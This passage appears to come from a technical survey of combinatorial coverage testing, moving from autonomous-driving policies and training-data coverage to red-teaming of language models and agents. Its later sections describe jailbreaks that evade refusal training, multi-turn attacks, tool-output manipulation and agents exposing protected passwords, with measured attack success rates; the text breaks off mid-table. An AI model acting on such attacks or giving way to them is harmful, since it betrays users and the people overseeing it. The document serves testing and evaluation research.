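The best recent evidence on the shape of real failure regions comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), which tested the driving policies InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive in CARLA, in scenes including merging, changing lanes and crossing a junction. In each scene, one vehicle approaches at the speed limit and another is stopped on the road ahead. The researchers varied the distances to both vehicles and the starting speed of the tested car. They calculated the distances so that a safe manoeuvre always existed, and normally ran each setting five times.

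MILE's merging failures were of a kind that suits a covering array. Starting from rest, MILE crashed in all 65 runs where the approaching vehicle was 10 metres from the merging point and the road ahead was clear for at least 40 metres. It waited safely when the vehicle was at 7.5 metres and merged safely when it was at 12.5 metres. The failure therefore depends on very few levels, but the dangerous band is less than 5 metres wide. A tester who listed 10 metres as a level would have found the failure at once, but one who listed only 5, 15 and 20 metres would have missed it with an array of any strength. When MILE started at 4 metres a second, the crashes moved to 7.5 metres, which is the slanted pattern described earlier. The band lies where MILE switches from waiting to merging, and other policies in the trial also had many of their accidents around that point.

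At a junction where it had to give way, Transfuser had an even simpler failure that almost any test method would find. When it started from rest with the approaching vehicle 5, 15, 20 or 22.8 metres away, it broke the right-of-way rule in all 300 runs, regardless of the distance to the vehicle ahead.

InterFuser's lane changes were much less regular. The table gives the number of collisions in five runs. The columns are the distances in metres to the stationary vehicle ahead, and the rows are the distances to the approaching vehicle:

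| | 0 | 1.9 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 240 | 280 | 320 | 360 | 400 | 440 | 480 | 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the approaching vehicle was 30 metres away, InterFuser had no collisions at any of these distances. At 20 or 25 metres, it had three collisions in five runs with 400 metres of room ahead and none with 80, although more room should make a lane change easier. A tester who chose 0, 120, 200, 440 and 520 metres as the five levels would have seen no collisions in either row. If every cell in a row had the same risk, the collisions would rarely be this uneven by chance. But five runs are too few to measure the risk in any one cell, because even with a 15% crash rate, all five runs would be free of collisions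 44% of the time.

Li and colleagues explain that in most of the unexpected accidents, the car had already changed lanes safely before the approaching vehicle failed to follow it safely. Whether the policy is at fault therefore depends partly on the oracle. The same policy was also inconsistent when merging. Five runs from one setting produced four different verdicts, including accidents, a safe merge and a safe wait. In dozens of merging cells, LMDrive left the road in one run out of five, so a single run of any of them would probably have passed.

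The traffic-light tests show that a missing level can conceal a serious failure. InterFuser passed in 28 of 30 settings, and in the other two it did not clear the junction in time. The researchers then noticed that it drove through red lights. Their settings concentrated on the difficult moment when the light is about to change and left out the ordinary case of a car arriving at a red light, so a policy that ignores traffic lights altogether can do well in such a test.

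### Small changes to the camera image

A learned policy can also react sharply to changes in the image that look minor. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars while software altered what its sensors recorded. They tested an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and, separately, a modular system that uses lidar. They first applied 72 alterations to recorded data, then tried those that ran fast enough on the moving car:

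| Alteration | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera image | average squared steering error of 0.80 | finished the route at full strength |
| High-pass filter on the camera image | average squared steering error of 0.10 | collision at full strength, after 96% of the route |
| Random removal of lidar points | 74% of detections kept | finished the route at full strength |
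| Impulse noise in the lidar points | 96% of detections kept | failed at all three strengths |

A tester who used the recorded data to choose alterations for the input model would probably have kept the raindrops and left out the filter. The averages also hide brief errors. A change in white balance barely affected the steering on average, but at worst it moved the steering command by about a sixth of a wheel turn.

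The 119 test drives included only about one for each alteration and strength, so some of these contrasts could be luck. The overall pattern is less likely to be luck, because it appeared with both sensors and many kinds of alteration. If a small change in the image can decide the outcome, two runs from the same cell can end differently because of details as small as the exact position of a shadow. A tester cannot practically list all such details as parameters.

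### Failures that build up during a run

The parameters of a scene usually describe how it begins, but a failure may depend on what has happened since. In tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, a car driving with parts of its camera image blacked out strayed about 20% farther from its reference path, on average, in the period before a failure than in successful runs. In their tests of a lidar system, parked vehicles disappeared from the list of detected objects for a few frames and then reappeared. The system detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of frames during successful runs, so someone counting detections would have seen little cause for concern. The researchers think even a brief gap can cause a collision.

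*AD$^2$* (2026) reports a similar weakness under deliberate attack, where intermittent disturbances were enough to make advanced end-to-end policies fail catastrophically. A parameter with the levels "disturbed" and "undisturbed" would not record when the disturbance occurred, and adding the timing would require a parameter for every moment of the drive.

A second disturbance can cancel the effect of the first. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that reason about a scene before they act, and tested them in closed-loop simulation. The attacks usually made driving less stable, but in runs where the model would have failed anyway, they occasionally changed the type of failure or reduced the number of incidents of one kind. This undermines the condition that a faulty combination always causes a failure.

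A policy can do well on recorded drives and still have such problems. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that end-to-end models often predict well on recordings but make errors that compound once they control the car. A small steering error puts the car in a position that was rare in the model's training data, where the next error is likely to be larger.

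These failures can be described by the states the car passes through, such as its position, speed and distance from others at each moment. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, look for states from which the original policy will eventually crash but better actions could still prevent it. Their method overrides the policy only in those states and then returns control to it. In simulated city driving this cut safety incidents by 48%, so nearly half of the incidents were still preventable after the car had entered a dangerous state. A table of starting conditions does not list those states, and of two runs from the same row, one may enter such a state while the other does not.

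## Measuring coverage of training data and of the network itself

A learned policy gets its behaviour from its training data, so gaps in that data may be a better guide to its failures than a list of scene parameters. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. The paper attributes this to combinations missing from the training images, such as a husky in snow or a wolf in a town.

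### Comparing two datasets

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to measure such gaps. Let S be the set of t-way combinations that occur in the training data, and T the set that occur in the data from deployment. The coverage difference is

|T \ S| / |T|

The difference is the fraction of the combinations of t features occurring in deployment that do not occur in training. A difference of 0 means that training included every such combination found in deployment. For images, the features are usually metadata such as the time of day, because single pixels mean little.

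Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate coverage with four animals described by three features. The last three rows below add some animals that a model trained on those four might meet later:

| Animal | Dataset | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | training | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | training | yes | yes | woods |
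| Otter | training | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | training | no | no | woods |
| Kangaroo | deployment | yes | yes | woods |
| Echidna | deployment | yes | no | woods |
| Cod | deployment | no | no | ocean |

The training animals contain ten of the twelve possible pairs of values. The deployment animals contain eight pairs, and two of these are missing from training: hair without live birth (the echidna) and an ocean habitat without live birth (the cod). The coverage difference is therefore 2/8, or 25%. In the other direction, four of the ten training pairs are missing from deployment, so the difference is 40%.

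The kangaroo counts as fully covered because it has the same three values as the wolf, even though the training data contains no kangaroos. This measure misses anything the features leave out, just as a covering array misses a hidden variable.

### Whether missing combinations predict errors

Lanus and Freeman describe a model that learned to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The coverage difference correctly identifies the harder direction. Lanus and colleagues report that the northern images contained 98% of the pairs in the southern ones, while the southern images contained only 88% of the northern pairs. But this is one comparison between two regions, and a random guess would have a 50% chance of identifying the harder direction.

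In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 images at each of several rotations. Each image had four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region on a map that groups similar images. The map came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. An image counted as covered if each of the six pairs of its feature values appeared together in at least one of the upright images.

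| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Share of all errors that were on covered images | Pairs in rotated images missing from upright ones | Pairs in upright images missing from rotated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 93% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 93% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 75% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% | 74% | 7% | 15% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 65% | 9% | 28% |

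The network did worse on uncovered images at every rotation. But it also failed on most covered images once the rotation reached 45 degrees, and most of its errors at every angle were on covered images. At 90 degrees, it failed on about four out of five covered images, so a tester could not have relied on coverage to identify images it would handle correctly.

The overall coverage difference was also a poor warning. The share of rotated pairs missing from training stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy on all images fell from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse difference, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. It probably rose because the rotated images had moved to a smaller part of the map. It is harder to see why this difference should matter, since combinations that the model learned but that no longer appear ought to be harmless.

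Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error without the map. This dependence on the map makes the result less impressive, because an uncovered image may lie in a region where the training data had no example of that digit, and a classifier can be expected to misread it there. The tester also needs to know the correct digit to decide whether an image is covered, so the method can sort a labelled test set but can't flag unlabelled images while the system is in use.

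Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, looked for the same connection in six public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. For each dataset, they split the test examples into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, then measured the share of training combinations missing from each group. The two shares differed in nearly every case, which they take as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors.

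Group size alone could produce this result. One classifier got 92% of the rice grains right, so a typical test set had about 700 correct grains and 60 incorrect ones. Sixty grains contain fewer combinations than 700, regardless of why the classifier failed on them. The only case with almost no difference was a yeast classifier with 48% accuracy, where the two groups were about equally large. Cody and Freeman also found that the difference grew with accuracy, as it would if group size were the cause. Comparing the errors with an equally large random sample of correct examples would show whether group size explains the result, but they describe no such control.

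The best evidence comes from experiments that remove combinations from the training data. Lanus and Freeman describe a method that leaves out one combination, trains a new model from scratch, and tests it on images with and without that combination, while keeping the amount of training data and the model design the same. In satellite images of aircraft, missing combinations that involved the landscape or the hour of day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model found), with all p-values below 0.003. Image resolution and season had weaker effects. Where they were significant, the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.04, and these results would not remain significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons. The satellite's viewing angle had no significant effect.

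A missing combination can cause errors only if it involves features that matter to the model. A coverage difference that includes irrelevant features weights gaps in those features as heavily as gaps in the important ones.

### How often each combination occurs

A covering array needs only one example of each combination, but one example is rarely enough for training. Training adjusts the network's weights only a little for each example, so a single foggy image among 10,000 may have almost no effect on what the network learns.

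Suppose that 1 of 10,000 training images shows a pedestrian in dark clothing in fog, and 200 of 10,000 deployment images do. The coverage difference treats this combination as covered. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, offer a stricter comparison that flags a combination if it occurs more than T times as often in one dataset as in the other. With T = 10, it would flag this combination, because 200 is more than 10 × 1. The paper presents these measures as research tools and leaves the question of which are useful for assurance to later work.

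Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how uneven frequencies affect a model. They measured how often each combination occurred in an open dataset, made the frequencies more or less uneven, and trained several classical machine-learning algorithms. They report three observations:

- Uneven frequencies sometimes made performance worse and sometimes improved it.
- Standard measures of how important a feature is did not predict the effect.
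- Adding more data did not always remove the effect.

These observations make it hard to set a rule such as "at least 100 examples of every pair". An uneven dataset may help if deployment is uneven in the same way. Collecting more data from the same streets would add foggy scenes but would not increase their share of the dataset. Lanus and colleagues call their work a pilot study, and it did not involve a driving network, so we still don't know how many examples of pedestrians in fog are needed to train a driving policy.

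### Choosing which images to collect

A more modest use of coverage is to list which data to collect. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the car supplier Bosch, in which a child jaywalks at an intersection. Experts described the scene with ten features, including the time of day, the state of the road, haze, shadows and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. They added a constraint that a wet or icy road always has reflections, which left 9,216 possible scenes and 321 pairs of values.

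The team already had eight scenes, which contained 175 of the pairs, or 54.5%. They gave these to PICT, a program that builds covering arrays and can start from existing tests. It listed 15 more scenes that would complete the pairwise coverage, for a total of 23. Without the existing scenes, it needed 21 in total. Each new scene is a description, such as a dry road on a cloudy day with a child in high contrast, and the team can render or photograph a matching image.

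Gladisch and colleagues compared this with collecting scenes at random. Sets of 21 random scenes missed about 28 pairs on average, sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 usually covered every pair. They sampled each value with equal probability, but fog and ice are uncommon in ordinary driving, so covering every pair with scenes from ordinary driving would probably take much longer.

The list is useful for a test set, which should include each known effect at least once. The evidence is mixed on whether training on the same images would improve a detector, and Gladisch and colleagues note that training may need many images of each combination. Lanus and Freeman report that adding a few images from a new region to the training data helped more when the images were chosen for their missing combinations than when they were chosen at random. But when Cody and colleagues retrained their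 digit network only on uncovered images, its accuracy on the new rotation did not improve. Mixing uncovered images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Drawing images from the whole region of the map around the uncovered ones worked better. The uncovered images alone may be too scattered to learn from, and in the digit experiment the network also no longer trained on its original data.

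Another result is weaker evidence for coverage than it looks. Cody and colleagues trained one network on digits rotated by 15 degrees and a second on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, then tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The second got about 85% right, compared with 73% for the first, and had 232 uncovered test images instead of 1,337. However, it also had a third more training images, and some of them were at 30 degrees, one of the three test angles.

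*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) applies the coverage difference to a related choice, which unlabelled examples people should label next. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (2025), propose filling gaps with synthetic images mixed with real ones, and relate each gap to the model's total risk:

R = Σ p(o) R(o)

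Here, o is a subgroup of situations, such as pedestrians in fog, p(o) is its share of all situations, and R(o) is the model's average loss within it. They argue that R(o) tends to be high for a subgroup with few training examples, so even small errors there can raise the total risk considerably. The formula supports this only if the subgroup is common in deployment or its errors are very severe. If pedestrians in fog make up 1% of situations and the detector misses half of them, they add 0.5 percentage points to its overall miss rate. If the car moves to a foggy coast where they make up 20%, they add 10 points, even though the training data and the detector have not changed.

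### Neuron coverage

Testers can also look for untested behaviour inside the network. Neuron coverage is the share of the network's neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea comes from statement coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. If no test activates a neuron, testers have not seen what the network does when that neuron is active.

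The t-way version counts combinations of neurons in the same layer. Suppose a layer has three neurons. One test switches on only the first two, and another switches on only the third. Every neuron has been active, so neuron coverage is 100%. But each of the three pairs of neurons has four possible on-off combinations, making twelve in total, and the two tests produce only six of them, so pairwise coverage is 50%.

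A tester can't build a covering array for neurons, because the tester can only choose images and see which neurons respond, not set the neurons directly. Some combinations are also impossible. If one neuron switches on when the image's brightness is above 0.5 and another when it is above 0.7, no image activates the second without the first. A layer of 1,000 neurons has almost two million pairs of on-off states, and usually nobody knows how many of them real images could produce. Tests that cover 60% of the pairs may therefore have missed many that are possible, or none.

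Tests can cover every neuron's on and off states and still miss a simple fault. Suppose a neuron outputs 30 − d when a pedestrian is d metres away and d is below 30, and zero otherwise. The next layer should multiply this by 4 to get the braking force as a percentage, but training has produced a weight of 2. A test at 40 metres leaves the neuron off and one at 29 metres switches it on, so both states are covered. At 29 metres the car brakes at 2% instead of 4%, which makes no difference to the outcome. At 5 metres it brakes at 50% instead of 100% and may hit the pedestrian, but a test at that distance would not increase coverage.

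Early experiments with coverage inside networks had mixed results, according to Cody and Freeman. Li, Ma and colleagues made the sharpest criticism in 2019, when they argued that natural images produce only a small part of the possible combinations and that most of the rest come from adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. A tester who tries to raise coverage would then mostly collect images that no camera records. In their first experiments with natural images, Li, Ma and colleagues also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs that the network misclassified.

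Cody and colleagues' digit experiment does not refute this second finding, although they say it clearly does, because they measured something else. They counted combinations of four features, and argue that this is equivalent to measuring coverage at the network's input layer. But the input layer receives pixels, whereas one of the four features was the correct answer and another came from a separate network. Their results may support measuring coverage of the data, but they do not weaken the criticism of neuron coverage.

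NIST is also doubtful about neuron coverage for driving. Its page on autonomous systems says it is "far from clear" whether neuron coverage is significantly related to correctness and safety. It suggests that the measure may be too simple, just as statement coverage is a poor guide to how thoroughly ordinary software has been tested. *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a joint project between NIST and Virginia Tech, calls existing statistical and structural measures badly inadequate for many problems with autonomous systems, and favours measuring the input space. NIST develops tools for measuring the input space, so it is not neutral, but the weakness it describes is real. A car's camera also records many images a second, so one ordinary drive could activate most of the neurons without including a single dangerous situation. Researchers have nevertheless applied the idea to language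 models, computing coverage from a model's internal representations.

### What either measure would have to show

Before a coverage measure could serve as a guarantee, testers would have to show that uncovered cases fail more often than covered ones of similar difficulty. The satellite experiment is a good model. In a driving version, testers would train two policies on equal amounts of data, with a condition such as fog at night in only one of the training sets, and run both policies through the same simulated scenes. They should count collisions as well as missed pedestrians, because a car can recover from a brief error. For neuron coverage, they would compare test sets of equal size, because a larger set tends to have both higher coverage and more failures.

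The second requirement is that covered cases can be trusted, and the digit experiment is discouraging on this point. Moustafa and colleagues state a suitable condition, which is that performance in each subgroup must reach a set target with a set probability. Checking this takes far more data than covering each combination once. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that the detector in Bosch's jaywalking example misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in every one of the 321 pairs. By the same union bound as for random tests, each pair needs about 870 independent images without a miss. The state of the road and the time of day alone have 20 combinations, so the test set needs at least 17,000 images, compared with 21 for pairwise coverage. For the two million pairs in a layer of 1,000 neurons, each pair would need about 1,740 images, and many of those pairs may never occur on a real street.

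## How red-teaming of AI models measures coverage now

To red-team a language model, testers send it prompts, and a judge, usually another language model, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. If the target is an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email or a payment service, the judge also looks at what the agent did. Some prompts ask directly for something harmful. Others are jailbreaks, which present the request in a way meant to get past the model's training to refuse it. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work.

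That rate doesn't measure how many different weaknesses the attempts found. Automated attackers can write thousands of prompts, but they tend to settle on a few that work, much as the genetic search in the braking trials kept returning to the same pedestrian. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) add that expert red-teaming is expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a fixed benchmark contains only failures known when it was written. They required their own attack generator to cover six threat categories, including data theft and misuse of tools, and defined coverage as the share of categories with at least one detected failure. The generator found 47 confirmed weaknesses across all six categories in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts found 12 with the same budget.

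Coverage in this sense falls as the model gets safer. A model with no failures would score zero, however many prompts the testers sent. Most other measures count what the testers tried, which avoids this problem, but they use different criteria for whether two tests count as different.

### Grids of risk and style

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into a grid of 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles. The styles come from Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method that searched for attacks on a fixed model and kept them in an archive sorted by such attributes. The risk categories come from the list behind Llama Guard 4, a safety filter, but the researchers removed sexual content and abuse of code interpreters, so a full grid may contain no attacks of those kinds.

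DACE trains an attacker model and a defender model in turns against each other, so the target changes during the search. The attacker gets a bonus for using cells with few attacks. The bonus is the increase in the archive's entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacks fill the grid, divided by the largest increase that any cell would give. An attack in the emptiest cell gets a bonus of 1 if it succeeds and 0.5 if it fails.

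Over the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks reached 106 of the 120 cells (88%). Attacks from MAGIC, an earlier method without the bonus, reached 55 (46%). The entropies were closer, at 3.457 for DACE and 3.382 for MAGIC. An entropy of H corresponds to an even spread over e^H cells, so DACE's attacks were as concentrated as an even spread over about 32 cells, and MAGIC's over about 29. Most of the additional cells must have contained very few attacks. Some of the difference in coverage may come from labelling, because DACE's attacker specifies its target cell, whereas the researchers labelled MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

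DACE's final archive filled all 120 cells. With only two attributes, covering every pair of values means filling every cell, so a covering array would save no tests. It would save tests only if the grid had more attributes, such as language, length or number of turns.

Yu and colleagues' grid describes a single message, so it leaves out the number of turns in a conversation. To check whether this mattered, they tested the trained defender with attacks spread over several turns, trying ten strategies for each of 158 harmful requests. At least one strategy worked for 125 of the requests, down from 150 before training. The same defender had resisted every adversarial prompt in WildGuardTest, a benchmark of single messages, so the number of turns made a large difference.

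### More attributes, and a comparison with random prompts

ASTRAL, an automated tester for language models, fills a matrix of feature combinations such as topic, style and persuasion technique. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* that filling the matrix soon becomes impractical. Eight features with five values each have 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each. The same features have only 700 pairs of values from different features.

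Sorokin and colleagues use a genetic search instead. Each test is a list of feature values covering style, content and alterations such as typing errors. One language model writes a prompt to match the list, the target answers it, and another model scores the answer. The search then recombines the lists that led to the least safe answers. The researchers compared this with 4-way combinatorial tests and with random ones, giving each method two hours per run and averaging over six runs. The table shows their results for harmful prompts:

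| Target model | Failures, search | Failures, 4-way | Failures, random | Failure types, search | Failure types, 4-way | Failure types, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.5 | 26.8 | 21.0 | 35% | 45% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 412.3 | 193.7 | 198.0 | 63% | 69% | 70% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 98.7 | 56.2 | 50.7 | 56% | 66% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 216.2 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 58% | 73% | 76% |
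| GPT-OSS-120B | 155.3 | 21.2 | 20.8 | 25% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 269.2 | 120.5 | 96.3 | 63% | 64% | 72% |

To compare how many types of failure each method found, the researchers grouped similar failures from all the methods, then sampled the same number from each method. The search found by far the most failures but the fewest types. A variant that rewards prompts for being unlike earlier failures reached 60% of the types on average, compared with 50% for the original search, but random prompts reached 65%.

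The 4-way tests found more failures than random prompts on five of the six models, though only on Qwen 3-8B was the difference large compared with the variation between runs. Random prompts found at least as many types of failure on every model. So this comparison gives little reason to prefer 4-way selection for red-team prompts.

The coverage formula explains why the two methods had such similar results. Runs in the study averaged about 900 tests. With five values per feature, 900 random tests contain 76% of the 4-way combinations. A complete 4-way array would need at least 625 tests, and the arrays IPOG generates would usually need well over 900, so the combinatorial runs may have ended before covering every combination.

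The results were less clear for a less dangerous target, an open-source assistant that controls car functions such as windows and lights. The 4-way tests found 1.6 to 3.2 times as many failures as random tests, but they found only 28% of the failure types, while random tests found 54%. Here, too, the two kinds of test set may have contained different mixtures of requests. On BMW's industrial version of the assistant, neither method consistently found more failures.

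All these counts depend on two further language models, one that writes the prompts and one that judges the answers. The prompt writer may leave out a feature, so a combination can count as covered without appearing in the text, much as CARLA may place fewer pedestrians than the tester requested. The judge also makes mistakes. It had an F1 score of 0.79 on 1,000 labelled answers, where 1 would mean it found every unsafe answer and raised no false alarms. Only about 21 random tests per run counted as failures on GPT-OSS-120B. If each run had 900 tests and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the safe answers, about nine of those 21 would be false alarms.

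### Composed tests for agents

An agent's behaviour depends on its tools as well as on the prompt. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds tests from three lists: 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments, such as email or code hosting. A language model compiled the lists from about 800 research papers. For each pair of risk and method, the paper's program, VERA, samples ten environments and drops those that lack what the test requires. This produced 39,078 test goals, 1,600 of which became runnable cases. Each case has a prepared environment and a script that checks afterwards whether the harm occurred, for example whether the agent exposed a protected password.

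The 1,600 cases can include at most 17% of the pairs of risk and method, because there are 124 × 77 = 9,548 pairs and each case contains one. (Some pairs may make no sense together, and excluding them would raise this limit.) The limit is 43% for pairs of risk and environment, and 69% for pairs of method and environment. But Feng and colleagues report their results for broader groups, eight of risks, 11 of methods and ten of environments, and every pair of these groups has results. The same cases therefore cover either all pairs of risk and method or less than a fifth of them, depending on how finely the tester divides the lists.

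They tested four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. Attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the attacker controlled only the user's messages, and in 93.9% when the attacker could also alter what the tools returned. At such rates, coverage hardly matters for finding failures, because almost any small set of tests will include several. Coverage would matter more for an agent that seldom fails. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that combinatorial and random testing of ordinary software differed only when failures were rare.

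A case in VERA also specifies a test less exactly than a row in a covering array does. A second agent plays the attacker for up to ten turns and changes its approach if the target refuses. A pass means that this attacker failed this time, and another might have succeeded with the same risk, method and environment. If the attacking agent reports failure, VERA records a pass without running the script, so a harmful action that the attacker overlooked would also count as a pass.

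### Auditing the benchmarks

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, try to measure what existing agent benchmarks leave out. In their tests, harm comes from the agent's mistakes with its tools, not from malicious users. For example, the agent replies to the right invoice email but takes the payment link from a different, forwarded message.

Their audit has four steps:

1. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that an environment allows and ways in which each could go wrong. It writes 20 test cases for each of 25 such patterns, or 500 in all.
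2. A language model turns each unsafe case in an existing benchmark into a short rule that would have prevented it. The researchers keep a small set of rules that together prevent all the benchmark's unsafe cases.
3. They add these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and run the new cases.
4. The share of new cases that remain unsafe under all the rules is the uncovered rate.

The uncovered rate across 12 environments from three benchmarks averaged 45% for an agent with GPT-4o-mini, 30% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% with Llama 3.1 8B. So an agent that follows rules learned from a benchmark can still make many mistakes the benchmark would not have revealed.

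The rate also depends on the agent being tested. In one benchmark's health environment, it was 69.6% with GPT-4o-mini, 18.2% with Llama and 13.4% with the stronger GPT-5. The benchmark was the same each time, so the differences come from how the agents behaved and how well they applied the rules to new situations.

Chen and colleagues also report that the uncovered rate rises with the number of test cases before levelling off. They take this as a sign of growing coverage, but the rate is a proportion, which would average the same for 10 randomly sampled cases as for 100. The rise must come from the order in which the language model wrote the cases, and it doesn't show how much of the range of unsafe behaviour the cases reached.

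The researchers also compared the new cases with the benchmark's more directly, labelling each case by what went wrong, at which step, and in what scenario. In most environments, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases had no match in the benchmark. The researchers also put the share of novel patterns at about 11%, which is consistent with the first result if it refers to all generated cases. Both figures depend on a language model's judgement of whether two scenarios are the same. A case counts as new if its scenario is new, even if the benchmark already contains the agent's mistake.

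### Coverage inside the model

All of these measures depend on somebody's list of attributes. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its categories from the model's internal activity. It resembles neuron coverage but is meant to ignore activity unrelated to safety.

They first run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record the activity in its middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which the prompts differ most. Some of these have a recognisable meaning, such as weapons or self-harm. Every new prompt gets a score for each direction, and six coverage measures summarise the scores of a test set. One of them is pairwise:

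PCC = (pairs of directions on which at least one prompt scores above the threshold for both) / 2,016

where 2,016 is the number of pairs among 64 directions. This is weaker than pairwise coverage of on-off parameters, because it counts only the case in which both directions are "on" and ignores the other three combinations.

The researchers tested the measures by adding different kinds of prompt to a set of harmful ones. A useful measure should rise for successful jailbreaks and stay nearly level for rephrased copies and harmless prompts. The table gives the average change over three models and two collections of harmful prompts:

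| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rephrased copies | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The neuron measures rose most for harmless prompts, so a tester who tried to maximise them would favour harmless prompts. In one trial, half of the available prompts were harmless or rephrased. At the halfway point, about 75% of the prompts selected using RACC's single-direction measures were useful, compared with 25% of those selected using the neuron measures. Random selection would have given about 50%.

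The evidence that RACC scores successful jailbreaks higher than other harmful prompts is weaker. When the researchers varied the settings on one model, Vicuna, ordinary harmful prompts from SorryBench raised the three single-direction measures more than jailbreaks did in eight of nine settings and tied in the ninth, although the paper's text describes the opposite.

A more basic problem with the pairwise measure is that a full score doesn't rule out further failures. On Qwen 2.5, the original test set already had practically 100% pairwise coverage, yet the researchers could still add new successful jailbreaks. The prompt that covered the most pairs on Vicuna was hardly an attack, since it asked how to protect user data from hackers.

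The 100 starting prompts also limit what the measures can detect. When Wei and colleagues chose them from two categories of harm and then tested prompts from two other categories, coverage was 25% lower than for prompts from the original two. A test set about a new kind of danger would therefore score low, although it might be what the tester lacks. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. The experiments used only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

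### Covering arrays applied to prompts

RACC is designed to treat a rephrased prompt as redundant. Some combinatorial tests of language models instead check whether rewording a prompt changes the answer. Garn and colleagues (2023) applied pairwise testing to synonym replacement. A sentence with five replaceable words and three choices for each has 243 versions, but 15 are enough to include every pair of choices.

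Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, vary the order of the answers to multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders. The researchers cover every order of any three options with a sequence covering array, the method described earlier for the order of events. Six orders are enough:

ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

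Each of the six orders contains four sets of three options, and together they include all 24 possible orders of three options exactly once. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old, 1,467 questions from eight subjects, with the options in their original order and in these six. The model passed a question only if it chose the same answer all seven times, whether or not the answer was right. It often failed, and for some questions at least half of the reordered versions changed its answer.

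The array covers the order of the options relative to one another, but not every position in the list. Across the seven versions, options A and D are each first, second or fourth, but never third. A model that goes wrong whenever the correct answer is third would therefore pass every question whose correct answer was originally A or D. Only questions whose answer was originally B or C would reveal the fault.

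## What a t-way guarantee would say in a red-team report

The grid in *DACE* has 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles, so 120 tests are enough to fill it. A red team that also wants to vary the language, the user and the tools can no longer try every combination. Suppose it describes its tests of an AI assistant with six attributes:

| Attribute | Levels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
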